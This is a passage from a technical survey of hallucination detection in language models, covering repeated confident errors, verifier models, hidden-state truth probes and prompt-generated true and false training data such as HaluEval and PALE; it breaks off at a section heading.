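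*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to more prompts, including ones that ask for accuracy. The models then gave wrong answers in 4% to 14% of cases on questions they had answered correctly six times out of six. They gave 9% to 43% of these wrong answers with certainty, depending on the model, question set and measure of certainty. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

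Six correct answers don't prove that the model has the knowledge stored in a usable form, so the team looked for independent evidence by steering the models, which means changing their hidden states in the direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had always got wrong. Since steering adds no facts, the difference suggests that the right answer was more often available in the first group.

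In both studies, methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain did poorly on errors the model made with certainty. In *HACK*, a probe on the hidden states did much better on these errors, and including more of them in its training data improved it further. Tan and colleagues similarly found that probes lose some accuracy on repeated errors, but less than measures of uncertainty do.

### What is known of the causes

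Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors may come from misconceptions common in the training text or from biases introduced by later supervised training, but they don't establish the cause. None of the studies here tested the first explanation with a controlled experiment, for instance by adding a falsehood to the training text and measuring how often the model repeats it.

There is more evidence about instruction tuning, the further training on following requests that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Mistral model. In the base version, about 20% of the errors on known questions had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more.

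In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and tokens such as "Saint", "St" and "C" had a combined probability of about 0.5. The most probable single token was "Mos", with 0.31, so greedy decoding began a wrong answer even though the right one was more probable in total.

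A wrong answer counts as a commitment failure if the first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In nine instruction-tuned models, such failures made up between 16% and 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. These figures overstate how often a model was close to the right answer, because in about 80% of commitment failures the wrong answer began with the same token as the right one. If a model answers "Adam Levine" when the answer is "Adam Smith", the probability of "Adam" doesn't show that the model was close to answering "Adam Smith". Commitment failures in which the wrong answer began with a different token made up 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers.

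In the stricter cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Llama models. In base models, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes larger models commit more strongly to an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

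But most of the stricter cases can't be repeated errors. If the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2, the wrong first token has at most 0.8, so 15 samples at temperature 1 would all begin with it less than 4% of the time. At a probability of 0.57, that would almost never happen. Resampling should expose most of these errors, even though greedy decoding always produces the same mistake. Errors are more likely to be repeated when the right and wrong answers share a first token. In the largest instruction-tuned models, once an answer had begun with "George Washington", the next token often had a probability near 1, even when it was "Carver" and the right answer was the president.

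Instruction tuning probably makes models more confident in their errors, but that doesn't explain why a model repeats a particular falsehood in every sample. Learned misconceptions are still a plausible explanation for many of these repeated errors.

### Rewording the question

If an error depends on how a question is phrased, rewording the question may expose it. Zhang and colleagues have a model write ten rewordings and discard any that change the meaning. The model under test answers the rest, and the score is the share of these answers that conflict with the original answer.

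The comparison has to include the questions, because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?". In this example, all three of the rewordings shown led to the right answer, so the original answer gets the maximum score of 1.

On 500 questions about prime numbers, the AUROC for detecting GPT-3.5's hallucinations rose from 0.66 with ordinary resampling to 0.99 with rewording. On 500 questions about senators, it rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

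These scores provide little information about natural hallucinations. Every number in the first set was prime, and the team wrote the false answer "No, it is not a prime number" for each. A model that answered "prime" to every reworded question would have got a perfect score without testing any of the numbers. The senator questions have the same flaw, because the right answer was always no.

Two smaller sets of 250 questions each give a fairer test, since GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and people labelled them. AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, and from 0.71 to 0.77 on questions from real Google searches. Most of the gain came from the first few rewordings, and the team suggests that two to four are enough in practice.

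*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) instead compares the model's normal answer with one that begins with an expression of doubt, such as "I am not sure but it could be", or of certainty, such as "It must be". Asked which American author was married to Grace Nail Johnson, a model normally named W. E. B. Du Bois, but switched to Walter White when its answer had to begin with doubt. Both answers were wrong, since her husband was James Weldon Johnson, but the switch still reveals the error.

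Rewording the question is a fairly good way to detect the errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, because the model answers the plain question correctly. But it works less well the more certain the model is of its wrong answer. In *HACK*, the high-certainty errors under two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41% on questions from Google searches, compared with 4% to 14% for random samples of errors. Rewording cannot detect an error that the model repeats under every phrasing, as it might with a common myth.

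### Asking a second model

Comparing a model's answers with those of a second model can expose a repeated falsehood, because the second model may not have learned it. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of two smaller open models. On HotpotQA, comparison with Guanaco 33B gave an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.81 for rewording alone. On the Google questions, it gave 0.73, against 0.77 for rewording. The comparison also depends on how well the second model can answer the questions. On the senator questions, the smaller models often refused to answer, and comparison with Guanaco caught only 46% of the false answers.

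Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, asked how much better self-consistency checks could get without a second model. They recorded in a table how strongly each of ten sampled answers entailed each of the others, then trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors from the table. The network's performance estimates the best result any formula could get from the same information. The best existing methods came close to it on TriviaQA and SQuAD, so better formulas would add little.

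Adding a table of agreement between the first model's answers and a second model's answers raised this estimated limit, sometimes even when the second model was weaker. A simple weighted average of the disagreement among the first model's own answers and the disagreement between the two models came close to the new limit.

A large second model is expensive. With a 7-billion-parameter model under test and a 70-billion-parameter one as the verifier, the comparison adds about ten times the computation of the original check. Xue and colleagues therefore propose calling the verifier only when the first model's answers neither clearly agree nor clearly disagree:

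- If average disagreement among the first model's answers is below a lower threshold, accept the answer.
- If it is above an upper threshold, flag the answer.
- Otherwise, sample answers from the second model and flag the answer if the two models disagree too much.

The first rule can miss repeated errors. They have the lowest possible disagreement, so the method accepts them without consulting the second model, unless the user sets the lower threshold so low that even unanimous answers are sent to it. The method therefore saves computation by not using the second model on the questions where it could reveal a repeated error.

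Their results fit this concern. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, AUROC rose by at most 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the question set. The method got 70% of that gain by calling the verifier on 40% to 49% of the questions, but it had to call it on 72% to 87% to get 95%. Much of the benefit probably came from questions on which the first model's answers agreed fairly well. Someone mainly worried about repeated errors should instead send the stable answers to the second model.

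The second model can check the first model's answer without generating any text. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs the answer through the second model and measures how improbable its tokens are under that model. This needs no labels and only one pass through the second model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the measure predicted correctness better than the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

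### Reading a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues also have a second model read the answer, but they train a probe on its hidden states. One probe scores the answer from the hidden states of the model that wrote it, and another from those of the verifier. The final score is

score = (1 − λ) × s(writer) + λ × s(verifier),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the team chose on validation data. The method needs labelled answers to train both probes, but no extra sampling.

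Qwen2.5 14B was the verifier for the other three models, and Llama 3.1 70B was the verifier for Qwen2.5 14B. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Across all models and both question sets, AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.08 for probes trained on the same question set they were tested on. Probes trained on the other set had more room to improve, and their AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10.

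The team attributes this to the verifier compensating for the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. A test with different verifiers partly supports this explanation. Qwen2.5 7B wrote the answers, and its own probe scored 0.825 on the repeated errors in SciQ.

| Verifier | Weight on verifier (λ) | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
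| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The small verifiers were slightly worse than the writer's own probe, but combining the two gave a modest gain of 0.01 to 0.02. The verifiers' hidden states therefore contained some information that the probe lacked.

The large verifiers produced most of their gain when used alone. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight on the writer's hidden states was zero, even though the two models belong to the same series. The simplest explanation is that a much larger model can answer more of the questions correctly. That makes the method useful for checking a small, cheap model with a large one, but less useful for checking the strongest model available.

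### Errors that different models share

A second model can expose only errors that it does not share. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. *HACK* also found that, among questions that both models in a pair could answer, their errors under altered prompts overlapped by only 9% to 16%.

Other evidence suggests that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.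 *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) also found that wrong answers are systematically correlated across models, and used the correlations to classify the models.

The findings are compatible because they measure different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, and their models had to pick answers from a short list. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that Llama answers correctly, and it counts only errors that Llama repeats in every sample. The models in that test also wrote their answers freely.

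Suppose Llama correctly answers 60% of the questions on which Qwen makes a repeated error, and gives Qwen's wrong answer to half of the rest. The two models then share an error on 20% of the questions. If Llama repeats that error in every sample for only half of those questions, the figure is 10% under Tan and colleagues' definition. Comparing single answers would still miss the full 20%, so 9.6% probably understates how often a second model would fail to expose an error.

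The overlap also depends on which models are compared. On HELM, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, so a closely related model makes a poor verifier. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement on errors, compared with only about 2 points for having the same developer.

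The 9.6% comes from checking a 14-billion-parameter model with one five times its size, which is a favourable case. Two leading models of similar strength would probably share more of their errors, and the benefit of checking with a second model may shrink as models improve. None of these studies measured how often today's strongest models make the same mistakes on open-ended questions.

Some repeated errors may be correct answers marked wrong because the reference answer is itself wrong. A model that gives the right answer to such a question every time is then counted as repeating an error. Such cases would make detectors look worse than they are, and they would matter more for large models, which make fewer real mistakes.

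## Reading truthfulness from hidden states

Probes are based on the idea that a model's hidden states can separate true statements from false ones even when its output does not. They detected repeated errors better than methods based on a model's answers or token probabilities.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a model needs information about truth to predict text well. For example, a text is likely to call "The sun orbits the Earth" a misconception, but after "The Earth orbits the sun" it may turn to the other planets. They note that a model may still write a false statement because of random sampling, or because several true continuations split the probability between them. It may also start a sentence that is hard to complete truthfully. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible start, because Pluto used to be the smallest planet,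 but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

In all these cases, the hidden states at the end of the false statement may still differ from those at the end of a true one. If the model never learned the fact, the hidden states can show at most that it was guessing.

### The basic recipe

Most probes work as follows:

1. Feed a question and an answer to the reader model, which is the model whose hidden states the detector uses. It need not be the model that wrote the answer.
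2. Take the hidden state of one token at one layer, usually the last token of the answer.
3. Do this for many answers with known labels, and train a classifier to predict the label from the vector.

To check a new answer, a program computes its vector the same way and runs the classifier on it. The reader model doesn't change.

Azaria and Mitchell's detector, SAPLMA, applies this method to single statements. Its classifier is a neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units that outputs the probability that a statement is true. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the classifier has about 1.1 million weights, compared with about 7 billion in each model it was tested on.

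The training data consisted of 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, the team took true statements from tables and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

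The team trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't learn facts about the test topic. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT 6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%. Asking OPT whether the statements were true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. The same classifier also scored 54% on vectors from BERT, an older language model, which suggests the wording alone did not reveal the labels.

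Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, compared output and hidden states more closely. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat about the same statements and counted a statement as true if "Yes" was more probable than "No". This method was right 62% of the time. Probes on the model's hidden states after a similar question were right about 79% of the time on topics absent from the probes' training data. Part of the gap may come from the fixed cut-off, since models can lean towards one of the two words.

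SAPLMA did less well on sentences that OPT had written itself. Azaria and Mitchell gave the model a true statement, let it write the next sentence, and had three people check 245 of those sentences. The best layer reached an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%, because the classifier rated too many sentences as true. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%, but they needed labelled sentences of the same kind to find that threshold.

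### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, propose a simpler classifier that needs no training by trial and error. It averages the hidden states of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

The vector θ points from the average false statement to the average true one. The probability that a new statement with hidden state h is true is then

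p = σ(θ · (h − m)),

where m is the average of all the training vectors and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 0) for an equal number of false ones. Then θ = (2, 2) and m = (2, 1). A new statement at (3, 1) gives θ · ((3, 1) − m) = θ · (1, 0) = 2, so p ≈ 0.88.

The more common choice is logistic regression, which adjusts the direction until it separates the training examples as well as possible. If the statements also vary in some other respect, such as topic, and that variation overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the direction to compensate. This improves accuracy on data like the training data but may reduce it on other data. Marks and Tegmark use a version of their probe with a similar correction only when the test data resemble the training data. That version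 is σ(θ · Σ⁻¹(h − m)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors around their own group's average.

### Evidence for a truth direction

An accurate probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with truth in its training data, such as how common a phrase is. Marks and Tegmark tested for this in Llama 2 models, using simple statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words.

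They first plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups, although the plotting method did not use the true/false labels.

Next, they tested probes on kinds of statement the probes hadn't been trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. Text probability can't explain all of the results. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, so true statements with "not" tend to be less probable than false ones. A probe trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on statements like these.

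Finally, they tested whether changing the hidden states would change the output. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter model to label Spanish translations as true or false, and added θ, computed from statements about cities, to the hidden states of false translations. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false translations like true ones, θ had an effect of 0.77, compared with only 0.13 for the direction from logistic regression.

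This last experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because a mass-mean direction computed from probable and improbable text, with no reference to truth, had an effect of 0.70. This may be because true translations are usually also more probable. There is good evidence that larger models separate simple true and false statements along a shared direction. But the statements were uncontroversial, so the experiments can't show whether that direction tracks truth or common belief, and a probe that detected common belief would fail to flag familiar myths.

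### Labels from logical consistency

SAPLMA's labels came from reference tables and human checking. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses no labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a yes-or-no question has exactly one right answer.

For each question, a program writes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". A probe assigns each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). These should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training therefore minimises the average over all questions of

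L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The second term stops a probe from getting zero loss by answering 0.5 every time, since that now gives a loss of 0.25. Before training, the program subtracts the average "Yes" vector from the vector of every "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word.

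Across five models and ten datasets, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. In UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy stayed about the same (82.1% without the prompt and 83.8% with it), so the hidden states were still informative when the model's answers had become less reliable.

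The loss does not determine which of the two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on each test set, which slightly overstates the method's accuracy. More seriously, properties other than truth also satisfy the constraints. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge. If every question mentions someone's opinion, for example, exactly one of the two answers agrees with it, so a probe for agreement would have a loss of zero.

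### Labels from Wikipedia

*Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) generates labels automatically from text that a model writes. Its method, MIND, cuts a Wikipedia article just before a randomly chosen name or other entity and has the model continue it. The continuation counts as correct if it starts with the original entity, and as a hallucination if that entity doesn't appear in it.

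These labels are noisy. If an article is cut after "She was born in" and the next word is "Vienna", a model that continues with the correct year of birth gets a hallucination label. The classifier agreed with the automatic labels only about 72% of the time, and training it on more than about 4,000 examples did not improve it further.

Su and colleagues tested MIND on more than 3,000 hand-labelled sentences generated by six models. MIND's scores correlated more closely with the human labels (0.43 to 0.52) than those of the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT (0.31 to 0.41). SAPLMA's correlation was close to zero or negative. The team suggests that SAPLMA had overfitted to training statements that the models had not written.

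However, the test passages closely matched MIND's training data because both were continuations of Wikipedia articles. On SAPLMA's true and false statements, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found MIND no better than guessing. The *OpenHalDet* benchmark keeps MIND's classifier but trains it on labelled answers, because the Wikipedia labels are too closely tied to their original setting.

### Labels from a model's own answers

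A deployed chatbot produces large numbers of answers that nobody has labelled. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, try to sort such answers into probably true and probably false, and then train a probe on the result. They assume that most answers are true and have hidden states near the average, while hallucinations lie further out along a few directions. The method has five steps:

1. Collect the model's answers and take the hidden state of each one's last token.
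2. Subtract the average vector from each, which gives centred vectors f(i).
3. Find the k directions v(1), …, v(k) along which these vectors vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. It also gives each direction a weight s(j), which is larger the more the vectors vary along it.
4. Score each answer by how far it lies from the average along these directions: ζ(i) = (1/k) Σ s(j) × (f(i) · v(j))².
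5. Treat answers with scores above a threshold as hallucinations and the rest as true, and train a small neural network on these labels.

With two directions of weights 10 and 4, an answer 2 units out along the first direction and 1 unit out along the second scores (10 × 4 + 4 × 1)/2 = 22. An answer 0.5 units out along the first and 1 unit out along the second scores 3.25. A threshold of 10 would label the first answer a hallucination and the second answer true.

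The AUROC scores for Llama 2 7B Chat were as follows. The version of contrast-consistent search shown was trained on the same answers as HaloScope.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| EigenScore | 0.519 | 0.740 | 0.717 | 0.464 |

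The same classifier with real labels scored 0.810 on TruthfulQA, only slightly more than HaloScope. Using semantic entropy instead of ζ to sort the training answers gave 0.660, which means much of HaloScope's advantage came from how it assigns labels.

HaloScope does use some labels, though. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. The formula for ζ contains no information about truth, so an answer could lie far from the average just because its subject or wording is unusual. The labelled answers help to find settings where the more distant answers tend to be false.

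The TruthfulQA result is also imprecise because the test covered only about 200 questions. A different random split gave 0.764, and smaller training sets gave between 0.73 and 0.76 with no clear trend. The gap of 0.024 between HaloScope and the classifier with real labels is therefore too small to mean much.

### Semantic entropy as the target

A probe can also learn to predict a model's uncertainty. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) store a hidden state from the model's greedy answer, sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and train a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. The method requires sampling only for training and does not require knowing the correct answers.

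The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. When the team gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data had included no passages. Some high scores had a trivial explanation, though. The BioASQ question set includes many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe could do well just by recognising them.

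The entropy probes detected hallucinations about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. On new datasets, the entropy probes were better by 2 to 11 points of AUROC on average, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a model's hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on the outside world.

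The entropy probes did not match semantic entropy computed from ten samples. They probably also miss repeated errors, as semantic entropy does.

### Choosing a layer and a token

Middle layers often work best. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that layers near the input process low-level features of the text, while the last layers mainly predict the next token. Information about the whole statement would then be easiest to find in the middle layers. The table gives SAPLMA's accuracy at five of the 32 layers, including the results on OPT's own sentences with an adjusted threshold.

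| Layer | Llama 2, prepared statements | OPT, prepared statements | OPT, its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 65% | 65% |
| 20 | 81% | 71% | 66% |
| 24 | 76% | 69% | 70% |
| 28 | 73% | 65% | 71% |
| 32 (last) | 71% | 64% | 71% |

HaloScope worked best at around layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 7B Chat. Kossen and colleagues found that later layers predicted semantic entropy best for answers of a few words, while middle layers were more often best for full sentences. The next token in a full sentence usually depends much more on grammar or wording than on whether the answer is right, so the last layers contain less of the relevant information.

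Later layers sometimes do better than middle ones. On OPT's own sentences, the late layers did best, which Azaria and Mitchell could not explain. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained SAPLMA on one topic at a time, the last layer of Llama 2 7B Chat gave 66% and the middle layer 58%. It is therefore worth comparing layers on labelled data that resemble the answers the probe will check.

The choice of token is more settled. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and those before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole answer. In Su and colleagues' tests, using the last token alone gave 71.2% accuracy, averaging over all tokens gave 69.9%, and combining the two gave 71.9%. For complete sentences, Marks and Tegmark prefer the full stop to the last word, because the vector at the last word can mostly reflect the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" are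 close together whether or not they are true.

Kossen and colleagues also predicted semantic entropy from the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything. These predictions were only slightly worse, and a program could use them to decline a question in advance. But the predicted score, like semantic entropy itself, is the same for every answer to the question.

### The cost of a probe

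A probe on the model that wrote the answer uses hidden states the model has already computed, so it doesn't need the extra answers that a self-consistency check does. Su and colleagues timed both approaches on Llama 2 7B Chat. The model took 1.52 seconds on average to write an answer. Checking it took 0.05 seconds with MIND and between 15 and 27 seconds with SelfCheckGPT, depending on the version.

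If a different model reads the answer, it must process the text once. This is still much faster than sampling, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time.

### The shortage of labelled answers

The savings come after training, which still requires examples of true and false answers. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, someone has to check about 20,000 of its answers to find 1,000 errors. Question sets with reference answers make checking easier, but only for the subjects they cover. Du and colleagues add that labelling has to continue as models and their outputs change.

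Labels that are easier to produce have their own problems. False statements made by swapping table entries look little like a chatbot's answers. Some of the labels from MIND and HaloScope are wrong, and semantic entropy measures uncertainty instead of truth. PALE prompts a language model to write a true and a false answer to each question, which gives equal numbers of both without waiting for the model to make mistakes.

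## Prompting a model to write true and false training answers

Prompt-guided data augmentation produces labelled answers in four steps:

1. Take a question, usually from a set that comes with reference answers.
2. Prompt a language model, called the generator model, for a truthful answer, and prompt it separately for a false one.
3. Discard answers that fail a quality check.
4. Label each answer by the prompt that produced it.

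Nobody has to read the answers to label them, so the labels are right only if the generator model does what the prompts ask. The model may be mistaken when asked for the truth, and it may write something true or dodge the question when asked for a falsehood. Even with correct labels, the true and false answers may differ in length or style, and a detector could learn that difference instead of learning to tell true from false. Methods differ mainly in how they deal with these problems.

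### HaluEval

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 30,000 false texts: 10,000 answers to HotpotQA questions, 10,000 replies in conversations and 10,000 summaries of news articles. They wanted to test whether language models recognise hallucinations, but later work, including PALE, adapted their procedure to make training data.

For each question, the prompt contains a relevant passage, the right answer and an instruction to write an answer that sounds plausible but is wrong. It describes four types of error and gives examples of each:

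- contradicting the passage, or inventing information that is not in it,
- misunderstanding the question,
- answering too generally or too specifically,
- drawing a conclusion that the passage does not support.

In one example, the question is which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false one is U.S. Highway 70. The prompt requires the false answer to be at most about five words longer than the right one, so that length doesn't reveal which is false.

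ChatGPT writes two false answers to each question. It receives the instructions for one all at once, and for the other in parts over a conversation. In response to another prompt, ChatGPT then chooses the better answer, given the question and the passage. The examples in this prompt pair a right answer with a false one, but ChatGPT is choosing between two false answers, so it should pick the more plausible one. The right answer comes with the question, so no model has to write it.

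For summaries, one type of error is a claim that is true but unsupported by the article, so the set covers unsupported claims as well as false ones.

Models from 2023 had difficulty recognising the false answers. ChatGPT judged 63% of the question-answering samples correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and 77% when it was also given facts retrieved from Wikipedia. Answers that are too general or too specific were easier to recognise than other false answers. They make up 51% of the false answers to questions, but only 9% of those that ChatGPT failed to recognise. Some of them may not be false, since "a highway in Kentucky" would be a vague but true answer to the question about Zilpo Road.

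### PALE's prompts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, introduced PALE and tested it on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, CoQA and TyDi QA. They reserved a quarter of each question set for testing and had Claude write a true and a false answer to each remaining question, which gave at most about 613 pairs for TruthfulQA.

The prompt for false answers tells the model that it is "a mature hallucination generator" and can use any suitable method. It then gives the question and the right answer. Unlike HaluEval's prompt, it has no list of error types, no examples and no length limit.

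The prompt for true answers contains only the question and instructions to give helpful, harmless and detailed responses. The instructions also refer the model to official documentation about "models and products". This reference is unrelated to the questions and looks like a leftover from a chatbot's standard instructions.

The filter prompt contains two answers and an instruction to pick the better one. It does not include the question, a passage or the right answer. It also does not specify whether one answer is true and the other false or, as in HaluEval, both are false.

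Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried ten prompt templates collected online. The templates for false answers cast the model as a storyteller, a master improviser or a "mythmaker" who invents case studies, quotes and statistics. Those for true answers cast it as a meticulous researcher, an encyclopedia or a trusted scholar. Detection changed little with the choice of template, or when GPT-4o or a small open model replaced Claude.

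This is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on one particular wording. But all the templates for false answers prompt the model to invent, while all those for true answers prompt it to give sober facts. If this difference also affects the style of the answers, it probably does so for every template, and comparing the templates would not reveal it.

### Why PALE still needs reference answers

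Li, Zhang and colleagues write that PALE does not require additional human annotation. This is true when the questions already have reference answers, because nobody needs to label the answers the model generates. But the published prompt for false answers has a slot for the right answer, although the paper's formula for this step includes only the prompt and the question. A hospital that wanted to train a detector on its own questions would first need someone to answer them.

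Including the right answer in the prompt helps prevent labeling errors. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia. If the prompt asks for a false answer without giving the right one, the model might well write "Riyadh", and the program would label this correct answer as a hallucination.

The prompt for true answers has no such safeguard. If Claude gets 10% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, about 61 of the 613 answers labelled true are false. These are natural hallucinations, the kind of error the detector is supposed to catch. This mislabelling is probably worst for common myths.

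A program could compare the supposedly true answers with the reference answers and discard those that disagree. PALE already has the reference answers, so this would take little extra work. The filter can't reliably remove those answers without the question or the right answer.

### One question through all the steps

The paper on PALE includes the question of where the company that purchased Aixam is based. Aixam is a French maker of very small cars, and the buyer was Polaris, an American vehicle manufacturer. The paper counts "Roseau, Minnesota" as true, and counts Michigan and Aix-les-Bains, a town in the French department of Savoie, as false. The following run is hypothetical, but it uses these answers:

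1. The generator model receives the question and the right answer, "Roseau, Minnesota", with a request for a hallucination. It writes "Polaris is based in Michigan", and a program correctly labels this false.
2. The generator model receives the question alone, with a request for a helpful answer. It overlooks that the question is about the buyer and writes "Aixam is based in Aix-les-Bains". The program labels this true, although it is the wrong answer to the question.
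3. The filter compares the two sentences. The one about Aix-les-Bains is a true statement about Aixam, so a model that can't see the question will probably prefer it, and the pair passes.
4. The program joins the question to each answer and runs both texts through the reader model, for example a Llama model. It stores the hidden states together with the labels.

The detector then learns from one correct label and one wrong one. If the generator model had identified Polaris as the subject of the question, both labels would probably have been correct. A strong model will answer most such questions correctly.

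Checking against the reference answer would catch the mistake in step 2, but it can also reject correct answers. Polaris was founded in Roseau and has its headquarters in Medina, Minnesota. If a generator model answered "Medina", it would be right, but the check would reject its answer.

### Rewriting a chatbot's replies

PALE's true and false answers come from very different prompts, so their wording may differ for reasons unrelated to truth. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (Zhang, Gangal and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by starting from the replies of the system being checked.

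GPT-4 acted as a chatbot in 2,000 conversations, with a set of facts to draw on, and then edited each reply in two ways. For the false version, it changed a detail so that the reply no longer matched the facts, and kept the word count about the same. For the faithful version, it removed or replaced whatever the facts did not support. Both versions keep much of the original wording. The method needs the source facts but no reference answer.

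They trained a small language model on the generated replies to detect hallucinations, then tested it on 312 hand-labelled replies. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught. They report macro F1, which is the average of the separate F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful replies. The detector scored 0.762, compared with 0.702 for the same model trained on HaluEval's data and 0.579 for a version of SelfCheckGPT. Each generated reply cost less than one US cent, while a human label cost 20 cents.

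A manual check of 100 conversations found that only 51% of the supposedly faithful replies were faithful, up from 41% of the chatbot's original replies. GPT-4 had repaired 11 of the 59 faulty originals and made one faithful reply unfaithful. The labels on the deliberately false replies were more reliable, since only 5% of those replies turned out to be faithful.

The detector learned something useful even though nearly half of its examples of faithful text were wrong. It also did better with the edited replies as faithful examples than with the chatbot's original replies, which gave 0.683. Still, the check shows that a model asked to write true text can often write false text, even when the relevant facts are in its prompt. A current model would probably do better than the 2023 version of GPT-4 used here.

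### Choosing error types and matching style

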